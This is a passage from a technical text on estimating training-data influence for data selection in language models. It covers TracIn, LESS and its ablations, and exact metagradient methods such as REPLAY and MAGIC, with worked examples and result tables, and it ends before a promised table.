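An influence function uses only the finished model, not the training steps that produced it. TracIn, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, adds up how much each training step on an example lowered the query's loss. It requires neither a Hessian nor the assumption that training reached a minimum. LESS adapted TracIn to instruction tuning in 2024, and researchers often compare new selection methods with it.

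### Deriving TracIn from one training step

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* begins with an ideal version of the score. Suppose each training step uses a single example. Every time the run takes a step on the example $z$, record the loss on the query $q$ before and after. The ideal influence is the sum of the differences:

$$I_{\text{ideal}}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \left[\ell(q;\theta_t) - \ell(q;\theta_{t+1})\right]$$

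The ideal scores of all training examples add up to exactly the query's loss at the start of training minus its loss at the end, because the losses in between cancel. Computing these scores requires measuring the query's loss after every step, so the developer would have to know the query before training begins. The practical version avoids this requirement.

1. For a small step, the query loss changes almost linearly with the parameters. As described earlier, a step on $z$ therefore lowers it by about $\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$, the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients.
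2. Add up these terms over all the steps that used $z$. If each step uses a batch of $b$ examples, divide by $b$.
3. Developers save the parameters only now and then, so evaluate the gradients at the $k$ saved checkpoints, as if the run had visited each example once per checkpoint.

The result is

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(q;\theta_i)^\top \nabla\ell(z;\theta_i).$$

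The formula also works for examples the run never used. It estimates what a training step on such an example would have done at each checkpoint. Selecting data from a pool relies on this, because the scoring model has usually trained on only a small part of the pool.

The model with training examples 1, 2 and 9 shows how much the checkpoints matter. Suppose a run starts at $\theta = 0$ and ends at the minimum, $\theta = 4$, and the query is at 2.

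| Example | Dot product at $\theta = 0$ | Dot product at $\theta = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +6 | 8 |
| 2 | +4 | +4 | 8 |
| 9 | +18 | −10 | 8 |

At the start, a step on any of the three examples raises $\theta$ towards 2, and a step on the 9 raises it most. By the end, $\theta$ has passed 2, and a step on the 9 moves it further away. The values at $\theta = 4$ are three times the influence-function estimates, since the curvature is 1 and $n$ is 3. With equal weights on both checkpoints, all three examples tie. The query's loss is 2 at both ends of this run, so the ideal influences add up to zero, and three equal positive scores can't be right. Two checkpoints are too few here, and a developer who used only the first would rate the one misleading example as the most helpful. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider the separate terms for each checkpoint an advantage because they can show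 whether an example matters early or late in training.

The TracIn paper tested the linear approximation in step 1 on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For 100 test digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step had a correlation of 0.978. This supports the estimate for a single step, but doesn't test whether the summed scores predict the effect of training without an example. On the same classifier, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step sum better than scores from the final checkpoint. Gradients are small once the loss has levelled off, so the paper recommends checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

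### How TracIn differs from an influence function

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares the formulas for the influence function and TracIn, which both multiply the query's gradient by the training example's gradient. The influence function takes both gradients at the final parameters and rescales their product with the inverse Hessian. TracIn omits the Hessian and sums the products over the training run.

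An influence function estimates the effect of retraining without a training example, while TracIn estimates how much of the change in loss during one training run came from steps on that example. TracIn treats each step in isolation, so it leaves out how skipping one step would change the parameters, and therefore the gradients, at every later step. According to the textbook, it is hard, if not impossible, to say which method is conceptually better, so the choice is left to experiments.

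Leave-one-out influence and TracIn treat duplicates differently. If a dataset contains ten copies of a useful example, each copy has a leave-one-out influence close to zero, but TracIn gives all ten the same high score because each training step on a copy lowered the loss. The TracIn paper counts this as an advantage, and it is one for explaining a trained model. It is a problem for selection, because a developer who keeps the top-scoring examples fills ten places in the data budget with copies of the same example.

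Without the Hessian, TracIn also lacks the correction for the rest of the training data that let Koh and Liang identify harmful 7s.

### How LESS builds its scores

LESS (low-rank gradient similarity search; Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) is a method for choosing instruction examples for a target task, given only a few examples of that task. It modifies TracIn to address three problems. TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, while developers tune language models with Adam. Its dot products favour short responses, and the gradients of a model with 7 billion parameters are too large to store for a whole pool of examples.

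1. **Warmup.** Train the scoring model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, that is, four passes over those examples. After each epoch, save the parameters and Adam's running averages.
2. **Pool gradients.** At each of the four checkpoints, compute the update that Adam would make for every example in the pool. Multiply it by a random matrix to shorten it from 135 million numbers (for Llama 2 7B) to 8,192, and store the result.
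3. **Query gradients.** Compute ordinary gradients on the query set at the same checkpoints, shorten them with the same matrix, and average them within each subtask (a subject or a language, for instance).
4. **Scores.** At each checkpoint, take the cosine similarity between the query gradient and the pool example's update. Multiply by the learning rate and add up the four values.
5. **Selection and training.** Keep the top-scoring 5% of the pool, using each example's highest score over the subtasks, and train a fresh copy of the model on it.

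The score for a query $q$ is

$$\text{Inf}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\!\left(\nabla\ell(q;\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\right),$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$ and $\Gamma$ is the Adam update. Xia and colleagues average the learning rate over the epoch because otherwise an example could score higher just for coming up early in the shuffled order.

Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the Adam update is

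$$\Gamma(z;\theta) = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\nabla\ell(z;\theta)}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\nabla\ell(z;\theta)^2 + \epsilon}}$$

for each parameter separately. Here $m$ and $v$ are the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly they change, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The division evens out the parameters. If gradients are usually about 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, Adam turns a typical gradient of (10, 0.1) into an update of roughly (1, 1). Only the pool example goes through this formula, because nobody takes a training step on the query.

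The exact score is circular under Adam because $m$ and $v$ carry over from earlier examples, so each example's influence depends on which others the developer selects. The warmup run avoids this by supplying averages from randomly chosen data. All candidates share these averages at a given checkpoint, which makes their updates more alike than their gradients.

Every entry of the random matrix is +1 or −1. For two nearly perpendicular vectors, the typical error in the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.011 at $d = 8{,}192$ and 0.031 at $d = 1{,}024$. The pool in the LESS experiments had 270,679 examples, and storing four vectors for each took 17.7 gigabytes. A developer can reuse these vectors for any new target task, because they don't depend on the query set.

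### Why short responses get high scores

A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so an example with a large gradient can score highly for almost any query it is loosely aligned with. The TracIn paper reports this problem with misclassified encyclopedia articles, which had large gradients and appeared as strong positive or negative influences on so many queries that they were filtered out. In instruction tuning, the examples with large gradients are mostly those with short responses.

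Suppose the query gradient is (1, 0).

| Example | Gradient | Length of gradient | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short response | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Long response | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The dot product ranks the short response first, but cosine similarity, which divides by the gradient norms, ranks the long response first because its gradient points in almost exactly the same direction as the query's.

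Averaging partly explains why longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. LESS defines an example's loss as the average over its response tokens, so its gradient is an average of token gradients. Xia and colleagues discuss a simple model in which every token gradient is a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise with total variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $L$ tokens then has an expected squared norm of $\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/L$. With $\|\mu\| = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 100$, a typical gradient has norm 5.1 for a response of 4 tokens and 1.4 for one of 100. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the noise isn't independent in real responses, because their tokens are related. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, a 2026 survey, describes a later analysis in which the gradient norm also falls as a power of sequence length.

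Short responses also contain a larger share of hard-to-predict tokens. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses on Dolly, a set of instructions with human-written responses. Losses ranged from 2 to 12 among the 1,000 shortest responses, which had 4 to 9 tokens, and were mostly between 1 and 4 for responses of 40 tokens or more. The first token is hard to predict because a response can open in many ways. In a short response, the end marker is also hard to predict, since the model has mostly seen longer responses. These two tokens raise the average loss of a five-token response a lot but hardly change the average for a 200-token response.

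When Xia and colleagues selected data for Llama 2 7B with dot products, the selected responses were far shorter than average, and the trained models did worse.

| Task | Random: score (tokens) | Dot product: score (tokens) | Cosine: score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

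MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TyDiQA of questions about passages in eleven languages, and BBH of difficult reasoning problems. Selection by dot product was worse than random selection on TyDiQA and BBH. On BBH, where the model has to write out its reasoning, the cosine brought the average response length almost back to that of the pool. On MMLU, the cosine raised the score by nearly three points while the responses stayed very short, at 15 tokens, so the gain must come mostly from something other than length. Short responses may suit MMLU because its answers are single letters.

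The cosine discards the size of an example's effect. To first order, a step on the short response in the example above lowers the query loss by more than three times as much as a step on the long one. An example with a gradient of (0.0009, 0.0001), from which the model has almost nothing left to learn, would get the same 0.99 as the long response. LESS scores are therefore not strictly estimates of influence, because they measure only the direction of an example's effect. Xia and colleagues would have preferred to select individual tokens, since some parts of a response help and others don't, but calculating a gradient for every token would have taken too much compute.

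The bias also depends on how training averages the loss. If every token in a batch has equal weight, as in the usual instruction-tuning loss, an example's contribution is proportional to its average gradient times its number of tokens. If the short response has 5 tokens and the long one has 100, the dot products become 15 and 90, and the long response scores higher even without cosine similarity. So part of the bias that cosine similarity corrects comes from a mismatch between the loss used for scoring and the loss many developers train on.

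It is less clear whether LESS still favours short examples. *TRIM* (Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, examples selected by LESS averaged 323 tokens, compared with 446 for those selected by TRIM. But TRIM used the same four datasets as Xia and colleagues, and the lengths listed for those datasets imply a pool average of roughly 320 to 350 tokens, including prompts. If both papers count tokens the same way, the LESS selection was about average and the TRIM selection was long. A random baseline with matching lengths would help to separate the effect of length from the other effects of selection. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) uses such a baseline, but it matches the lengths of prompts, while the bias comes from the lengths of responses.

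The same bias appears in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored attempts at a problem. *LearnAlign* (2025) found that selecting problems by raw gradients favoured those with much shorter responses and gave worse results. It replaces gradient length with a measure based on how often the model solves each problem.

### What happens when a part is missing

Xia and colleagues removed or changed the other parts of LESS one at a time, again selecting 5% of the pool for Llama 2 7B. The scores below are averages over MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, on which random selection scores 46.0. Some experiments ran the warmup on the whole pool instead of 5% of it, so each variant has its own reference score.

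| Change to LESS | Score with the change | Reference score | Warmup data in reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product instead of cosine | 45.7 | 49.3 | 5% |
| No warmup | 46.2 | 49.3 | 5% |
| One checkpoint instead of four | 47.8 | 49.3 | 5% |
| Plain gradients instead of Adam updates | 49.7 | 50.5 | whole pool |
| Only the signs of the gradients | 47.8 | 50.5 | whole pool |
| 1,024 dimensions instead of 8,192 | 48.4 | 49.7 | whole pool |

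Without the cosine or the warmup, LESS does about as well as random selection. But skipping the warmup also leaves only one checkpoint and no Adam averages, so the researchers had to use plain gradients from a single model. In separate tests, using one checkpoint lowered the score by 1.5 points and using plain gradients lowered it by 0.8. If these effects are additive, they account for most of the 3.1-point drop listed in the table for the missing warmup. Using gradients from Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already tuned on instructions, didn't help either and also gave an average of 46.2. Gradients from a tuned model are apparently not enough if its tuning data differed from the pool.

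A longer warmup raises the average slightly, from 49.3 with 5% of the pool to 49.9 with 25% and 50.5 with all of it. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that gradients change a lot at the start of instruction tuning and much less afterwards.

The evidence for Adam updates is weaker than the paper suggests. Plain gradients scored slightly higher on TyDiQA, at 58.1 against 57.9, and Adam's advantage came from the other two tasks. The last two reference scores in the table also appear to come from the same configuration, with whole-pool warmup, Adam updates and 8,192 dimensions. The score was 50.5 in one experiment and 49.7 in the other, which used a single run. That difference is as large as the one between Adam updates and plain gradients. The much lower score for signs alone is harder to explain by noise. Using only signs gives every parameter equal weight, which approximates Adam at the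 very start of training.

The average score rose with the number of dimensions, from 48.4 at 1,024 to 48.8 at 2,048, 49.2 at 4,096 and 49.7 at 8,192. Each increase is smaller than the noise just described, but this is the order one would expect if more dimensions make the projection more accurate. Using 1,024 dimensions takes an eighth of the storage needed for 8,192, and it still did clearly better than random selection.

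### The 2024 results

The pool combined four datasets. FLAN V2 and CoT (100,000 examples each) consist of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions, and the CoT examples include written-out reasoning. Dolly (15,011 examples) and Open Assistant 1 (55,668) contain open-ended requests with human-written answers. None of the four datasets contained obvious training data for the three target tasks. The query sets were small, with five examples per subject for MMLU, three per problem type for BBH, and nine in total for TyDiQA.

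Xia and colleagues trained three models from 2023. They averaged the results over three random seeds, except for the full pool, for which they report a single figure. The "LESS-T" column gives results for a different model trained on data selected with Llama 2 7B.

| Model and task | No tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | LESS-T 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | | 51.6 |
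| Llama 2 7B, TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B, TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B, BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

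LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, which is the strongest result in the paper. The average gain was 2.5 points. The text gives a range of 2 to 5 points across all models and tasks, but the smallest gain in the table is 0.6 points.

The main claim in Xia and colleagues' abstract is that training on 5% of the data "can often outperform" training on all of it. LESS beats the full pool in five of the nine cases, namely all three models on TyDiQA and Mistral on the other two tasks. Including the LESS-T results brings the total to ten of fifteen. "Often" is therefore fair, but Princeton University's blog post goes further and presents the selected data as better than the full pool for Llama 2 13B in general. When the data is selected with that model's own gradients, this is true only on TyDiQA, by 0.3 points, which is no more than the variation between seeds.

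Two of the five wins, both for Mistral, are also weak evidence for the selection itself. On MMLU, Mistral did best with no tuning at all, and the LESS subset only lowered its score by less than the full pool did. On BBH, LESS beat the full pool by 3 points, but a random 5% also beat it by 1.5. The clearest wins are Llama 2 7B and Mistral on TyDiQA, though Mistral's score there varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation 2.4). When Nagaraj and colleagues reran LESS on the same pool with Llama 2 7B, it again beat the full data only on TyDiQA.

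LESS selections transfer surprisingly well between models. When a larger or different model was trained on data chosen by Llama 2 7B, it scored higher than when trained on data it chose itself in three of six comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. The influence scores may therefore reflect properties of the examples that matter to many models, such as the kind of task and the format of the answer. If they mainly captured how a particular model learns, each model should do best with its own selection. Xia and colleagues argue more formally that transfer should work when the dot products between examples' gradients are roughly equal in both models.

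For Llama 2 7B, the paper also tests methods that need less compute than LESS. BM25, which ranks examples by the words they share with the query, scored 47.6 on MMLU, 52.7 on TyDiQA and 39.8 on BBH, at most 1.1 points better than random selection. Representation similarity, based on the hidden state at the last token, was worse than random on all three tasks. Training on the query set alone was no better than random selection on average. For every method, the query set was also used to choose which epoch's model to test, and this choice was probably noisy for TyDiQA, which had only nine query examples. These results cover 2023 models and one data pool. Later comparisons, including Nayak and colleagues' tests on a newer pool, are less favourable to LESS.

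The top-ranked examples show what gradient similarity responds to. For a Bengali question about a passage, BM25 and representation similarity selected Bengali examples of other tasks, such as filling in a missing word, while LESS selected an English question about a passage. For a BBH problem on whether a sentence about basketball is plausible, LESS selected an example whose response says that peanuts are vegetables because they are legumes. The response has the form of a reasoned true-or-false judgement, but its claim is questionable, so a high LESS score doesn't guarantee that a response is correct.

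On MMLU, no example in the pool had a negative score, so LESS identified none as misleading. One possible reason is that every candidate's update includes Adam's running average, which raises all the cosines if it already points in a helpful direction. Some examples had negative scores for TyDiQA and BBH, but Xia and colleagues read several and found no obvious pattern. They did not test whether removing such examples improves a model.

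### What LESS costs

On a single A100 GPU, the warmup took 6 hours, computing the pool gradients took 48 hours and the selection took less than a minute. The gradient step takes the longest because it needs a forward and a backward pass for every example at every checkpoint, over a million in total. Its running time grows in proportion to the pool, so at the same rate, the 5.8 million examples in Ivison and colleagues' largest pool would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

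LESS should take less time than training on the full pool for up to ten target tasks. Four epochs on 5% of the pool take 6 hours, so four epochs on all of it should take about 120. Selecting data and training on it takes 60 hours for the first task and 6 more for each further one, or 114 hours for ten tasks. However, LESS produces a separate model for each task, while full training produces one model for all of them. The best variant in the ablations, with warmup on the whole pool, saves no time because its warmup is already a full training run.

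Later measurements of LESS's running time vary widely. Nagaraj and colleagues timed it at 35.8 hours on one H200, a faster GPU, including 1.4 hours for the warmup. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports about 320 hours on four H100s for the gradients alone, and 460 hours for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. It also criticises LESS for requiring new gradients whenever the developer changes models. LESS does require this, but the transfer results suggest that a developer can sometimes reuse the selected examples instead. Xia and colleagues tested such reuse only between models of the same generation.

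Some researchers have tried to make the gradients themselves cheaper. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* reuses gradients from an earlier checkpoint instead of computing new ones each time. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, keep only the gradient of the model's final layer, which converts hidden states into token predictions. For each token, this is the prediction error multiplied by the hidden state:

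$$g = \sum_t \left(p_t - e_{y_t}\right) h_t^\top$$

Here $p_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. All three are available after a forward pass, so no backward pass is needed. In their experiments, computing gradients took at least 97% of the total compute for LESS and the final training, and the final-layer version cut the compute for that step by a factor of 9.7.

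Across 60 combinations of model, task and budget, scores with the gradients that take less compute differed from those with LESS by an average of 1.3 points in either direction, and from those with random selection by 2.6. Zhang and colleagues took their gradients from the base model, without warmup. LESS without warmup was barely better than random selection in the 2024 ablations, but these newer results suggest that warmup may be less essential than those ablations implied, at least for final-layer gradients.

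## Differentiating through the whole training run

TracIn and LESS leave out how a step on one example changes every later step. Researchers can account for this effect by treating each example's weight in the training loss as an input and calculating the derivative of the final query loss with respect to that weight. The result is exact for one run, with a fixed starting point and order of examples. Like any derivative, it describes small changes to the training data better than large ones.

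### Example weights as inputs

Give every training example $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss. A weight of 1 means ordinary training and a weight of 0 leaves the example out. If everything else about the run is fixed, the weights determine the trained model and therefore the query loss, $f(w)$. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use the name "metagradient" for the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. Here the choice is the weights, and the influence score is

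$$I_i = -\left.\frac{\partial f(w)}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w = (1,\dots,1)}$$

The minus sign gives helpful examples positive scores. The predicted rise in query loss from removing a group of examples is the sum of their scores.

For plain gradient descent, a step $t$ that uses example $z$ contributes

$$\eta_t\, \nabla \ell(q;\theta_T)^\top \left(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}\right)\cdots\left(I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1}\right) \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

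to the score, where $T$ is the number of steps and $H_s$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $s$. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, trace this formula to a 2019 method called SGD-influence. Each bracket describes what one later step does to a small shift in the parameters. Where the loss curves upwards, the step normally shrinks the shift, and where the loss is flat, the shift survives. TracIn has no such brackets and takes the query's gradient at step $t$ instead of at the end.

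The model with training examples 1, 2 and 9 is small enough to do this by hand. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes two steps on the average loss with a learning rate of 0.5. The steps move $\theta$ to 2 and then 3, where the loss on a query at 2 is 0.5. The backward pass starts with the query's gradient at $\theta = 3$, which is 1. In the second step, extra weight on an example $y$ moves $\theta$ by $(y-2)/6$ per unit of weight. In the first step it moves $\theta$ by $y/6$, but the second step halves that shift to $y/12$.

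| Example | Change in query loss through step 2 | Through step 1 | Score | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.167 | +0.083 | +0.083 | +0.057 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.167 | −0.167 | −0.198 |
| 9 | +1.167 | +0.75 | −1.917 | +0.181 |

The last column comes from repeating the two steps with that example's weight set to 0. The scores for the 1 and the 2 are about right, but the score for the 9 has the wrong sign. Without the 9, the run ends at 0.83, which is slightly further below the query than the original result was above it. The derivative is correct, since lowering the weight of the 9 from 1 to 0.99 reduces the loss by 0.0190 and the score predicts 0.0192. But removing the 9 entirely is too large a change for a straight-line estimate.

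### REPLAY: going backwards without storing every step

Automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute ordinary gradients, can also differentiate a training run. But it stores the intermediate results of every operation, and Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes terabytes even for a small digit classifier. Going backwards one step at a time requires storing only the state before each step, which consists of the parameters and Adam's two running averages. With 100 million LoRA parameters at four bytes per number, each state takes 1.2 gigabytes, so a run of 1,000 steps would still need 1.2 terabytes.

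Researchers long avoided this problem by working with very small networks, differentiating through only a few steps, or approximating. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced one such approximation, SOURCE. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, approximate unrolling uses the same backward recursion as the exact calculation but only estimates the result.

Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm computes the exact derivative and saves storage by repeating parts of the training run. Training must be deterministic so that a repeated segment reproduces the same states. For 1,000 steps split into ten segments at each level, the algorithm works as follows.

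1. Train once and save the state at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. Go back to step 900, train to the end again, and save every tenth state.
3. Go back to step 990, train to the end again, and save every state.
4. Carry the derivatives backwards through these ten steps. At each one, calculate how the example weights affect the query loss through that step and add this to the running total. Then calculate how the state before the step affects the query loss, and pass that to the step before.
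5. Delete the ten states, go back to step 980, and continue in the same way until step 0.

With $k$ segments per level, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states and runs the training steps $1 + \log_k T$ times. In this example, it stores 30 states, or 36 gigabytes, and runs the steps four times. A larger $k$ requires more storage but fewer repeats.

One backward pass through the training run gives the scores of all training examples for one query loss. Adam's running averages are part of the training state, so the scores include each example's effect on later updates through those averages. LESS could only approximate this effect with averages from its warmup run.

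Each backward step differentiates through a gradient calculation, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The implementation also needs higher numerical precision than usual and can't use the specialised software that speeds up normal training. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom put the computation required at three to five training runs for each output measured.

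### Why training has to be smooth

An exact derivative is useless if it changes completely when the example weights change a little. If doubling a small change in an example's weight doesn't roughly double the effect on the query loss, the developer can't predict the effect of removing data by adding up scores. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often gave infinite metagradients.

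Smoothness can be measured by training three times: with the original input, after a small change to it, and after the same change is made again. Each parameter is scored on whether the two changes move it in the same direction, and the scores are averaged with more weight on parameters that moved further. A result of 1 means that every parameter moved the same way both times, and −1 means that every parameter reversed. For an image classifier, a wider network, smaller final outputs and normalization before each activation function made training smoother, with a minor loss of accuracy.

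For language models, the main change is to Adam. The square root of $v$, Adam's running average of squared gradients, is extremely steep near zero, with a slope of 500,000 at $v = 10^{-12}$. Adding a constant $\epsilon_{\text{root}} = 10^{-6}$ inside the root reduces that slope to 500. The constant also shrinks updates for parameters with small gradients, so the scores apply to a slightly different training procedure than most developers use. Engstrom and colleagues report that a much larger constant, or a badly chosen learning rate, makes training non-smooth again.

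The only test of whether effects carry over from smooth to ordinary training comes from image classification. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 2.5% of the training images so as to lower accuracy as much as possible. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% with smooth training, and from 92.8% to 82.6% when they used the same images in ordinary training. Most of the drop carried over, though the images were designed to cause a large one.

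### MAGIC and its accuracy

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC uses REPLAY to compute influence scores. In their most relevant test, they trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model from 2024, with LoRA on instruction data and predicted its loss on 32 MMLU questions after removing a random 1% of the examples. (The main text lists three datasets, but the appendix lists the same four that LESS used.) MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. On an image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss well, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

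Accuracy falls as more data is removed, at a rate that depends on the model and data. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, computed exact scores for 500 queries on an image classifier and measured an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both fractions. Selecting 5% of a pool means removing the other 95%, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom discuss removing at most 20%.

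The high LDS values also depend on fixing the random seed, both when computing influence scores and when retraining to check them. Fixing the seed removes noise that no method could predict, and it is the right way to test what one specific model would have done with different data. But a developer who selects data will train a new model, usually with a different order of examples, and a high LDS on one fixed run doesn't show that the same examples would help the new model. In principle, one can average MAGIC scores over several seeds, but each seed takes another three to five training runs. The fixed seed also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC, which aim to predict the average over seeds.

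### Long runs

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found that MAGIC can fail badly on long runs. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. They scored 512-token blocks of training text by their effect on the loss for held-out problems, which required adding and then multiplying. The training data contained other two-step problems, but none that required adding and then multiplying.

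On a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the whole run, and the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass gave finite scores, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining. Scores for short windows, which start from a saved checkpoint and cover only the next few dozen or hundred steps, predicted retraining results much better.

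| Model | Steps covered | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86M | whole run, derivative limited | 64 | 0.17–0.22 |
| 86M | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 86M | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86M | 100 | 256 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 86M | 25 | 512 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 152M | 100 | 512 | 0.86–0.99 |

Batch size is another possible cause besides the number of steps, because the best results for the smaller model also used the largest batches. Lee and colleagues also tried much larger values of $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$, but the model then learned no arithmetic. They had planned a comparison with SOURCE, but SOURCE exceeded a 24-hour limit while processing the first segment of the run.

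Instruction tuning is an easier case because it starts from a pretrained model and usually takes fewer steps. The Gemma-2B result shows that MAGIC can work for a whole LoRA run. But the 200-step and 400-step windows failed even though they also started from partly trained models, so a developer with a new setup would have to check the scores against some retrained models before relying on them.

Even accurate scores were specific to one run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs that differed only in batch size, optimizer or $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$, and the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. The study did not test instruction tuning, but if the same holds there, it is a serious problem for selecting individual examples.

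Patterns at the level of data types were more stable. Fully worked arithmetic examples and single arithmetic facts each made up an eighth of the blocks in the 152M windows. In the window where the model first began to solve the test problems, the two types together supplied 57% of the most misleading 5% of blocks, and a similar share of the most helpful. When the researchers deleted all worked examples from that point on, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after random deletion. So a developer who removed the lowest-scoring blocks would mostly remove types of data that the model needed. (The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, which probably explains part of their importance.)

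### Matching the optimizer

Computing exact derivatives takes a lot of computation, so Deng and colleagues looked for the largest errors in an approximate backward calculation. Existing approximations assume plain gradient descent, even when the developer trains with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and tested it by leaving one example out of one training step, finishing the run, and measuring the change in loss. On Llama 3.2-1B, trained on 512 examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca, they obtained the following rank correlations for 50 left-out examples.

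| Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer made a clear difference at every learning rate, but the scores were good only at the lowest one. The actual rates never reached the listed values, because the learning rate was set to rise over the first 100 steps and the run, with eight examples per batch, lasted only 64.

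In tests on small image classifiers, the remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. Deng and colleagues attribute it mainly to the straight-line approximation. This probably doesn't fully explain the error on Llama, because MAGIC also uses a straight-line approximation and was far more accurate on Gemma-2B. The AdamW method also replaces the Hessian with an estimate from individual gradients, and for Llama it averaged scores from ten small random subsets of the parameters. In return, it estimates each example's effect on the final parameters without reference to a query, so scoring examples for a new query takes little more than a dot product.

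### One replay for a whole query set

MAGIC takes three to five training runs per output, so scoring each of the 285 examples in the MMLU query set in LESS separately would take between 855 and 1,425 runs. A developer who only wants to lower the average query loss needs the derivative of just one number, which takes three to five runs.

Chen and colleagues explain this with the chain rule. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the example weights, and $v_q$ the gradient of the loss on query $q$ at the final parameters. The metagradient for the query is $v_q^\top J$. REPLAY starts from a vector $v$ and computes $v^\top J$ without computing $J$. If it starts from the average of all the $v_q$, one replay gives the exact metagradient of the average query loss, with the same compute as for a single query.

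That may be feasible. At the speed reported for LESS, one epoch on its full pool with Llama 2 7B would take about 30 GPU-hours, so a metagradient would take roughly 90 to 150 GPU-hours. The warmup and pool gradients in LESS take 54. But each new target task needs another replay, while LESS can reuse its stored gradients. Averaging also hides which queries an example helps. LESS computes a separate score for each MMLU subject, and doing the same with exact metagradients would take 57 replays.

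Developers who do need separate scores for many queries can use a method from Chen and colleagues to estimate them from a limited number of replays. Each replay starts from a chosen combination of query gradients and requires an additional forward calculation through the run. The method approximates every query's scores from the combinations measured so far. Chen and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the combinations. MAGE minimizes the total error in the scores, and SPELL aims for the highest average LDS. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

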